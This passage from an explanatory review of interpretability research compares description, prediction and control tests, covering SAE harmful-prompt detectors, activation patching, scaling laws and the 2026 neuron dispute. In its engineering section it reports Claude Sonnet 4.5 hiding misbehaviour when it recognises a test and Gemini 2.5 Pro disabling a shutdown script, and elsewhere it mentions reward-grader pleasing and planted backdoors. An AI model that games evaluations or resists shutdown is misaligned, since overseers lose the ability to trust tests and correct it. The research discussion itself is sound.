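This result depends on the length of the vector, because a shorter vector produces a weaker patch. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we stretch it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their patches, the output rises to the full 5 and neuron 3 passes. But the misleading combination of neurons 1 and 2 then passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way. Without stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than neuron 3 keeps. The test therefore cannot distinguish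 the two in this network, although the reason differs from the one in the reply. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that a change of coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the real one.

The evidence from GPT-2 does not depend on the tiny network. Wu and colleagues object that patching the direction in GPT-2's neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the residual stream. They consider this a failure to find anything, so there would be no illusion to explain. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component can matter even if patching it alone does not change the answer, because several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal. For example, if patching each of three components removed half of the original preference for an answer, patching all three would reverse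 it.

The reply also criticises an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only force one particular answer. This criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the name-completion experiment, which used new names, places and templates in the test sentences.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion search, they got similar results, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the neurons. The two groups therefore agree about where GPT-2 carries the position of the name, but disagree about whether a weak direction through a normally unused route is part of the network's structure. The random-weights result favours Makelov and colleagues, because it shows that such a direction can exist in an untrained layer. Makelov and colleagues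 recommend searching in the residual stream, which earlier components cannot bypass, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

### SAE features and harmful prompts

A description can also fail to improve prediction. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to use SAE features to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features not to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe that uses all the activations.

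Both kinds of detector were trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that the detectors had not seen.

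The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with a detection score of about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts, measured in the same way as AxBench's. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. Detectors that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. The researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared it with a probe on the originals. The probe on the reconstruction had a detection score 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in simplified networks.

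Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few concepts in the model. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority, but mainly because several studies had reached similar results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), for example, found that simple methods without SAEs could match the apparent advantages of SAEs at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong baseline.

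Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on only a few concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. Even an SAE that divided activations perfectly into meaningful features, Marks argued, might not produce detectors that generalise better. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a detector may use. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a complete and clear set of concepts should have done better, and that a large gap suggests the SAE missed the right ones.

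Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one behind the labels. An SAE that captured the model's concept accurately would then do worse than a probe trained on the labels. The detectors were predicting how people had classified a prompt, not what the model would do, so the result is strong evidence against using these SAEs as detectors but weaker evidence that their features describe the model badly. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would test the description more directly.

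SAEs did help find a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the detectors, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

SAEs can also reconstruct data well without finding its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. If SAEs for language models are similar, some of their failures at prediction may result from incorrect descriptions.

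### When an estimate is accurate enough for control

An engineer who steers a model with feedback needs to estimate some internal quantity, change the activations, and estimate again. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, works out how accurate such an estimate has to be. Suppose the true quantity z and the estimate ẑ are both weighted sums of the activations h:

z(h) = b + β · h

ẑ(h) = b′ + β′ · h

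Here b and b′ are constants, β and β′ are lists of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose also that the engineer can move the activations only along a direction d. Starting from h₀, every reachable state is then h₀ + sd for some number s. The error of the estimate in that state is

z − ẑ = [z(h₀) − ẑ(h₀)] + s(β − β′) · d

The first term is the error at the starting point, and the second grows with the distance moved. The total is zero at every s only if both z(h₀) − ẑ(h₀) and (β − β′) · d are zero. The estimate therefore needs to be right only at the starting point and along the direction the engineer can move. If there are several directions, the same condition applies to each.

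An account can be wrong about part of a mechanism and still give perfect control from one starting point. For example, suppose that the true quantity is h₁ + 2h₂ + 3h₃, that h₃ starts at 1, and that the engineer can change only h₁ and h₂. The estimate h₁ + 2h₂ + 3 does not depend on h₃, yet it is right in every state the engineer can reach. If h₃ started at 2, the estimate would always be 3 too low.

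Feedback does not correct an error in the starting estimate. Suppose the engineer wants z to be 1, and the estimate starts at 0 when the true value is 0.2. Each edit closes half of the gap between the estimate and the goal, and the true value changes by the same amount as the estimate.

| Edits so far | Estimate | Gap the engineer sees | True value | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
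| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.075 | −0.075 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.199 | −0.199 |

After ten edits the engineer sees almost no gap, but the true value is about 0.2 too high. The true value was closest to the goal after two edits, and the later edits moved it further away while seeming to bring it closer.

The general formula also covers cases in which the true value responds more or less strongly than expected. If the engineer sees a gap of ê₀ at the start, and each edit multiplies that gap by p, the true gap after T edits is

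e = pᵀê₀ − m − ρ(1 − pᵀ)ê₀

where m is the true value minus the estimate at the start, and ρ is the proportion by which the true response exceeds the expected one. In the example, p is 0.5, m is 0.2 and ρ is 0. If ρ were 0.1, the true value would end up about 0.3 too high.

This formula is exact only when everything is linear, and transformers are not linear. Erramilli therefore tested it on small transformers, using edits whose effects had to pass through a further layer. The predicted final gap correlated with the real one at 0.952 and had the correct sign in 96 per cent of conditions. These transformers had two layers and were trained on a simple task, so the formula may be less reliable for a language model.

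### Better forecasts that did not improve the choice

Erramilli also studied cases in which an engineer must choose a single set of attention heads to ablate across all sentences. The engineer picked from 13 heads in GPT-2 small, aiming to weaken the model's preference for the right name by a specified amount, such as one logit.

Four statistical models learned from 160 sets of heads and predicted the average effect of unseen sets. The simplest added up a separate effect for each head. A more complex one allowed for interactions between groups of heads, such as backup heads taking over from disabled name movers, which lowered the average prediction error from 0.486 to 0.395 logits. The engineer then used each model to choose the sets whose predicted effects were closest to the target.

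If Yᵢ is the effect of a set on sentence i and t is the target, the loss from choosing that set is

loss = average of |Yᵢ − t|

The better predictions hardly changed this loss, which was 1.016 with the simple model and 1.015 with the complex one, because a set's average effect can be right even if its effect on every sentence is wrong. If the target is one logit, a set that lowers the preference by exactly one logit on every sentence has a loss of 0. A set that has no effect on half of the sentences and lowers the preference by two logits on the other half has the same average effect, but its loss is 1. The sets chosen with the complex model had average effects closer to the target, but their effects varied more between sentences, and the two differences almost cancelled out. Even choosing sets by their exact average effects would have found the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

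Erramilli then trained a model to predict the loss itself, using the same measurements and features of each set as a model of the average effect. In an early test it reduced the loss by 22.6 per cent. Ablating nothing would have reduced it more, but the engineer did not have that option. The next test added that option and used new sentences, with a target of one logit.

| How the engineer chose | Distance of average effect from target | Extra loss from variation | Total loss |
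|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted average effect | 0.286 | 0.807 | 1.093 |
| Predicted loss | 0.397 | 0.494 | 0.891 |
| Always ablate nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

Training on the loss reduced that loss by 18.5 per cent, even though the chosen sets were further from the target on average. Erramilli had picked the one-logit target because it looked promising in a pilot study. With a target of half a logit, the new model still did better than predictions of the average effect, but its loss was 46.2 per cent higher than the loss from ablating nothing.

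The approach also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, in a task that involved copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Training on the loss made it 8.9 per cent lower than predicting average effects did. In that model, allowing for interactions between pairs of heads cut the prediction error by about two-thirds, from 0.121 to 0.040. Both sets of results cover only a few heads and a narrow range of prompts.

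This improvement in control did not require a better account of GPT-2's mechanism. The models that Erramilli had trained to predict average effects did this well, but the engineer needed a different quantity.

### Why the results disagree

Lee and colleagues list three common reasons why causal interpretations fail to help engineers repair a model. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, the same change may have different effects on similar inputs, or several features may appear to control one behaviour with no way to tell which does (a problem of identifiability). They also cite an SAE feature for refusal that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

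Researchers can guard against some of these disagreements by scoring the quantity an engineer will use and by reporting results for each input as well as the average. Unfamiliar inputs and unused pathways are harder to guard against because nobody can list them all in advance.

| Case | What succeeded | What failed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing in GPT-J | Description: locating the layers that carry a fact | Control: choosing the best layer to edit | Redundant pathways: an edit in one layer can override others |
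| SAE features in Gemma | Description: identifying what activates a feature | Control: steering with that feature | Different targets: what activates a feature and what it does to the output |
| A direction in GPT-2's neurons | Control: weakening the preference for the right name | Description: showing that the neurons normally carry the name's position | Redundant pathways: the patch switched on a dormant route |
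| SAE detectors for harmful prompts | Description: finding readable features, one of which exposed a fault in the data | Prediction: classifying unfamiliar prompts as well as an ordinary probe | Different inputs: the SAE lost information that mattered more on new prompts |
| Ablating heads in GPT-2 | Prediction: forecasting average effects | Control: choosing which heads to ablate | Averages hiding variation: effects differed between sentences |

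## How biology, physics and engineering rank the tests

Suppose three researchers receive the cat-and-dog classifier. One wants to know how it recognises a pointed ear. Another wants to know how many mistakes it would make if its makers had trained it on ten times as many photographs. The third has customers who own pointed-eared dogs and wants the classifier to stop misclassifying those dogs. Any one of them could succeed without giving the other two what they want.

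Researchers often justify how they rank description, prediction and control by comparing their work with an older field. Those who take biology as their model tend to put description first, while those who follow physics put prediction first and those who follow engineering put control first.

### Biology: particular mechanisms first

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They compare training to evolution, a simple process that has produced very intricate organisms. If networks are like organisms, we should not expect a short formula to describe what is inside them, and it makes more sense to build something like a microscope and describe the mechanisms it reveals one at a time.

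Their microscope is a second network that stands in for the model's neurons. It uses 30 million features, many of which are interpretable, as the dictionary items of an SAE often are. For a single prompt, the researchers draw an "attribution graph", which shows the active features and how strongly each contributes to others and to the output. They then remove the minor parts and group related features by hand.

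One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph of the stand-in network is only a hypothesis about the real one, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

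In biology's ranking, the control test serves as a check on description, much as Woodward's theory of explanation would recommend. The check is limited because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at set values, so some of the effects inside the model were bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Even when suppressing a mechanism changes the output, that mechanism may not be the main cause. In another case study, the researchers examined a model that Anthropic had trained to please a flawed grader, whose quirks included a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing its features for the grader's quirks changed the answer to "vegetables". In the graph, however, those features contributed only weakly to the original answer, and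 stronger routes ran through features for ordinary cooking.

The main weakness of this work is that Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues call these examples existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some cases. For example, when they looked for signs that the model plans its rhymes, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems.

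A quarter is respectable for a new tool, but the figure measures how often the researchers were satisfied, not how often they were right. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) cites the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that misunderstanding often feels as pleasant as understanding. The risk of mistaking one for the other is greater with complicated systems, because it is easy to find a plausible story about how they work.

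### Biological methods on machines with known designs

Biologists can test whether their methods lead to correct explanations by using them on something that people built. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined doing this with a transistor radio. Biologists buy many identical radios and remove parts to see what happens. One laboratory finds that the radio falls silent without its long extendable aerial, which it names the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds that a different aerial, inside the case, is essential. The dispute lasts until somebody discovers the switch between FM and AM, which determines which aerial the radio needs.

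Both laboratories' ablations were valid, but each result held for only one position of the switch. The approach would also fail on a radio whose parts were all present but badly tuned. An engineer could repair that radio with a circuit diagram, which gives quantities as well as connections, so the engineer can work out what each part should be doing. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop a similarly formal language.

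Jonas and Kording ran a version of this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early Apple and Atari machines. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time as it ran video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because the games use the chip's general-purpose parts, such as those that add numbers, in different ways. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of other transistors was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although that was not their function either. More elaborate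 statistical methods detected some real features of the chip, including its clock signal, but none recovered its organisation, which an engineer could have drawn.

This result counts heavily against ablation and correlation, but less against the best experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Replacing the Texas features with California features tests what a group of features represents, as well as whether it affects the output. If Jonas and Kording had swapped the numbers held in two parts of the chip and correctly predicted the new sum, they would have been much closer to understanding its real design.

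The labels are still open to doubt, because a feature may be named after the prompt on which somebody found it, just as a transistor may be named after a game. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues note that this legal meaning hardly matters for the Dallas prompt but could be important for others.

Grace Lindsay thinks that artificial networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's tools than a microprocessor, because they resemble brains more closely. She counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, since people who know the right answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Researchers would judge a tool by whether it suggests a hypothesis that further experiments confirm. Measuring how selectively neurons respond, a favourite method in neuroscience, has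 already done badly by this standard. In artificial networks, a strong and selective response to something has proved to be a poor guide to a neuron's importance in processing it, contrary to what neuroscientists have long assumed.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo controlled real neurons without first describing a mechanism. They used an artificial neural network to predict how sites in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, would respond to images. They then used the network to generate images meant to drive a chosen site as strongly as possible. At a typical site, these images produced a response about 39 per cent above the strongest response to any natural photograph in the study. They also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

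A biologist who puts description first has to concede that good prediction was enough for this kind of control. But the control works only through images. The network was not built to predict the effect of cutting a particular connection in V4, and nobody can say in words what it has learned about the area. Anyone who wants to know how V4 recognises shapes now also has to explain the network, although it is far easier to experiment on than V4.

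### Physics: a few quantities first

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors, proposes "learning mechanics", a theory of neural networks in the spirit of the physics of gases. The theory would use mostly averages and other large-scale statistics to describe how networks change during training, and it would make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. Simon and colleagues do not regard the missing detail as a defect, pointing out that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world.

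Their best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), based on more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. DeepMind already had a much larger model, Gopher. The formula implied that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would reach a lower loss with roughly the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model and called it Chinchilla.

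| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula | Loss from a later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |

As predicted, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher. This is an impressive forecast for a formula with two variables, and making it required no knowledge of individual neurons or features.

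The formula does not explain why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents (0.34 and 0.28 above), and Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows. Most of the several candidate explanations appeal to patterns in the data, but none can reliably predict the exponents in realistic cases. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) likewise warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. A deduction from such a law seems closer to the sailors' tide tables than to an explanation, though it would count as an explanation on Hempel's view.

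The last column of the table shows that a good forecast can leave a fundamental question open. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered much of the original data from a chart and estimated the formula again. Both versions of the formula correctly predict that Chinchilla is the better model, but they differ on the constant, which is supposed to be the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The original estimate was 1.69, and the new one was 1.82.

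Some predictions in this style come with more of an explanation. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and a number called the learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Suppose that only one weight matters, that x is its distance from the best value, and that the loss near that value is (λ/2)x², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. A step changes x to

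x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then 1 − ηλ is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, x goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 and converges to 0, while at a curvature of 25 it goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and keeps growing in size.

The same number appears in real networks, which have vast numbers of weights and a much more complicated loss. When researchers trained three kinds of image network using all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. Later work explained that training does not diverge at this point because overshooting pushes the network towards regions where the loss curves less. There is still no explanation for why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

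Simon and colleagues also want their theory to be useful, which is engineering's standard. The best learning rate normally falls as networks get wider, so finding it for a large model takes a lot of compute. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network's settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can now find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This practical success helps people train a model but gives them no way to steer a finished one.

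An obvious objection to the physics approach is that it predicts only averages. A scaling law might predict the classifier's error rate to two decimal places but not which dogs it will mistake for cats. Simon and colleagues accept this limitation. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to deal with meaning, and leave questions about features and circuits to interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning.

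### Does better prediction cost understanding?

The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that the goals of prediction and understanding can conflict. Neuroscientists used to write simple formulas by hand for how a neuron responds to light or movement. These formulas predicted activity quite well in artificial laboratory conditions, so a scientist could pursue both goals at once. Artificial networks now predict neurons' responses far more accurately, including in more natural conditions, but the function they learn is hard to read from their weights, so scientists learn less from it.

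Chirimuuta's standard for understanding comes from physics, through the work of Werner Heisenberg, Richard Feynman and the philosopher Henk de Regt. By this standard, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone with a simple linear model of a visual neuron can see at once that more light in the region that excites the neuron will produce a stronger response. A perfect black-box predictor would fail this standard, and a large network comes close to being one.

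Chirimuuta adds that understanding does not have to consist of true statements. A simplified model that is strictly false may help scientists understand a system better than an accurate one. If so, a description test should not require a perfect match with the network.

This argument counts more against Bashivan and colleagues' work than against scaling laws. Their predictor was a deep network of the kind Chirimuuta has in mind, and Chirimuuta mentions that the trade-off affects some of the research from DiCarlo's laboratory. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is simple enough for anyone to see that extra text helps less and less, and that a bigger model can make up for a shortage of text only up to a point. But that simplicity limits its scope, because to forecast a model's answer to a particular question, a physicist would have to keep adding variables until the formula was no longer intelligible.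 ARC would accept even an explanation that nobody can read, as long as it gives good estimates.

However, the trade-off does not always hold. Chirimuuta bases it on two case studies and restricts it to models of what neurons compute. Nanda and colleagues' account of how a network performs modular addition is both intelligible and extremely accurate, because the network happens to do something simple. It is uncertain how often accounts of larger networks will be both.

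### Engineering: useful results first

In 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of essays criticizing the field. Casper complained that researchers judged explanations by whether they looked plausible, often on toy problems, and rarely showed that the explanations were useful. Casper argued that a good tool should help an engineer with a practical task, such as finding a fault, and do so better than the alternatives.

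Casper's standard was wider than control. An explanation could meet it by predicting how a network would handle new inputs, by guiding an edit, or by letting someone replace the network with a simpler system worked out from it. This last test is close to Lillicrap and Kording's idea of writing a network directly as code.

Casper and colleagues then built a test of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 hidden faults in an image classifier, each of which made it mislabel images containing a certain trigger. They tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a label. The tools often failed to reveal the trigger, even on images that contained it. As with the microprocessor, the researchers knew the right answer because people had put it there.

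The most influential recent statement of the engineering view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but was disappointed by the progress, including that of its own work on SAEs, which did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful prompts. It now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to complicated ones only when those fail.

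The Google DeepMind team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features worked no better. The Google DeepMind team concludes that a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough.

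The steering clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the conclusion that the tests had been hiding misbehaviour depends on what the vector represents. If the vector also contained something that encourages misbehaviour, the steering itself would have produced the 8 per cent. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility and thinks it unlikely. Ruling it out requires establishing what the vector represents, which is a question of description. An auditor has to answer that question, even though an engineer who only wanted to change the behaviour could ignore it.

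In another example, simple methods were enough, and the researchers never needed to look at the model's activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they said in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

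The pragmatic approach allows for research aimed at understanding, but tests that understanding by prediction. A researcher who thinks that a single direction in activation space makes a model refuse harmful requests can predict that removing the direction will make the model comply, and test this. For projects like this, Google DeepMind puts less emphasis on beating baselines and more on whether surprising predictions come true. It also warns that people can optimize too much for a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that only works when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any serious deception.

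*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that comparisons with baselines will determine which research survives. Studying a model's internals takes far more resources than using methods that ignore them. If both have to compete on the same task, the methods that perform best will survive, whether or not they taught anybody anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues similarly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps.

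Research aimed at understanding has sometimes led to practical improvements. Christopher Potts lists several cases in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new way of attributing a network's outputs to parts of its input. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in a different type of language model. These cases are evidence against the claim that interpretability has never been useful, but a comparison with baselines would be needed to tell whether it was the most efficient way to get the same improvements.

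### The case for full reverse-engineering

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gave his personal view a few days after Google DeepMind's post. Gao still wants to fully understand how neural networks work, and gives two main reasons.

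Observing behaviour is often not enough to tell rival hypotheses apart. Programmers can look for a fault by making the program print messages at various points, but each run reveals only a little, and the overall picture may be wrong. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, may reveal at once that they had made several false assumptions. Gao expects the same to hold for a model that might be hiding its intentions, since it could behave exactly like an honest one.

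Gao's other reason concerns future AI systems, which may differ greatly from current ones. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the problem disappears has no idea when it will come back, but someone who understood why the fix worked would have a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. There is little reason to expect a method that passes today's control tests for unknown reasons to work on future systems. This argument is strong against relying on one successful intervention. It is weaker against Google DeepMind's practice of testing explanations by their predictions, although those tests also use current models.

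Gao disputes the criticism that ambitious work lacks feedback, arguing that it has good measures of progress that are nowhere near exhausted. One test replaces the model's real activations with ones simulated from written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still works as well. Another applies causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit and makes the same check. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest forms of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions and gradually tighten them.

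As evidence of progress, Gao compares newer circuits with Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit in GPT-2. The attention heads alone in that circuit contain 1,664 channels (26 heads with 64 each). Gao and colleagues have since found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that use about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. Their test was also somewhat stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general training text rather than over sentences closely matched to the task.

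The comparison has an important weakness, which Gao acknowledges. The new circuits come from models that the researchers trained from scratch to have few connections, while GPT-2 already existed and had not been designed to be readable. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. A more immediate goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series. Researchers might then learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

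One commenter doubts that the goal makes sense. A capable model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up the relevant detail for each question would not be enough, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could still make the answer wrong. Gao could settle for answers that are only well supported, but even these are hard to get when other components compensate for whatever a researcher removes. The commenter also sees little difference between seeking such answers and the pragmatic aim.

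Another commenter defends the ambitious approach by arguing that a model trained with an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. With a fuller account of the model, developers could see what had gone wrong and correct the cause, and that account might be harder to evade. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible payoff justifies the attempt. That is a reasonable position for part of a field. Google DeepMind similarly calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop.

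### Researchers who use more than one ranking

The people in these debates are hard to sort into camps. Lindsey led the most prominent study in the biological style, but Lindsey's team also ran the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 that Google DeepMind cites as a model of pragmatic work. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey prefers to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. The steering experiment began with curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was not being tested.

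Nanda moved from a nearly complete description of a small network to the pragmatic programme. Gao defends description but measures it partly by prediction, since simulating a feature's activity from a written explanation means predicting that activity. Eric Michaud co-wrote both the proposal for learning mechanics and the 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Lindsey, Nanda and Casper also co-wrote the survey.

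The three fields differ most clearly when the tests disagree. Hase and colleagues, for example, found that causal tracing gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. An engineer could reasonably stop using it to choose layers. A biologist could keep the tracing results as a description of where information travels, and look for the mechanism that lets an edit in one layer override the others. A physicist might be more interested in why the choice of layer alone predicted the success of edits so well, and look for a simple law that explains it.

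## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are understood

Researchers had a similar disagreement in late 2026 over a claim about individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that people can understand most neurons in modern language models without first training a second network, such as an SAE, to separate their features. Cammarata had worked on circuits in image networks at OpenAI and had started its 2023 project to describe neurons automatically. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up with a commercial interest in the answer, published the essay in October 2026. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Goodfire had discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI.

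An OpenAI researcher called the essay a "major moment in scientific history", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. Critics replied that researchers still understand almost nothing about the best models. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides apply different tests of understanding.

### One main job per pole

The neurons in the invented cat-and-dog classifier output zero or a positive number. Neurons in newer language models can also output negative numbers. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activation is

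a = u × g / (1 + e^(−g))

The part with g works like a gate. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and they can respond to different things.

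In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

These are percentages of poles, not of neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Even those neurons could have two different jobs, one for each pole.

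For contrast, Cammarata says that OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the model, the tools and the question have all changed since then. OpenAI studied GPT-2 XL and used simulation scoring, which grades a description by how well it predicts activations. The new audit counts how many jobs a pole has. A pole might have a single job that nobody has described well enough to predict its activations, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

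### Cats, cars and the shape they share

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated features in the same neuron because they don't interfere with one another. On this view, finding one feature a neuron responds to gives almost no clue to the others, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study the network.

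Cammarata had accepted this explanation but now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

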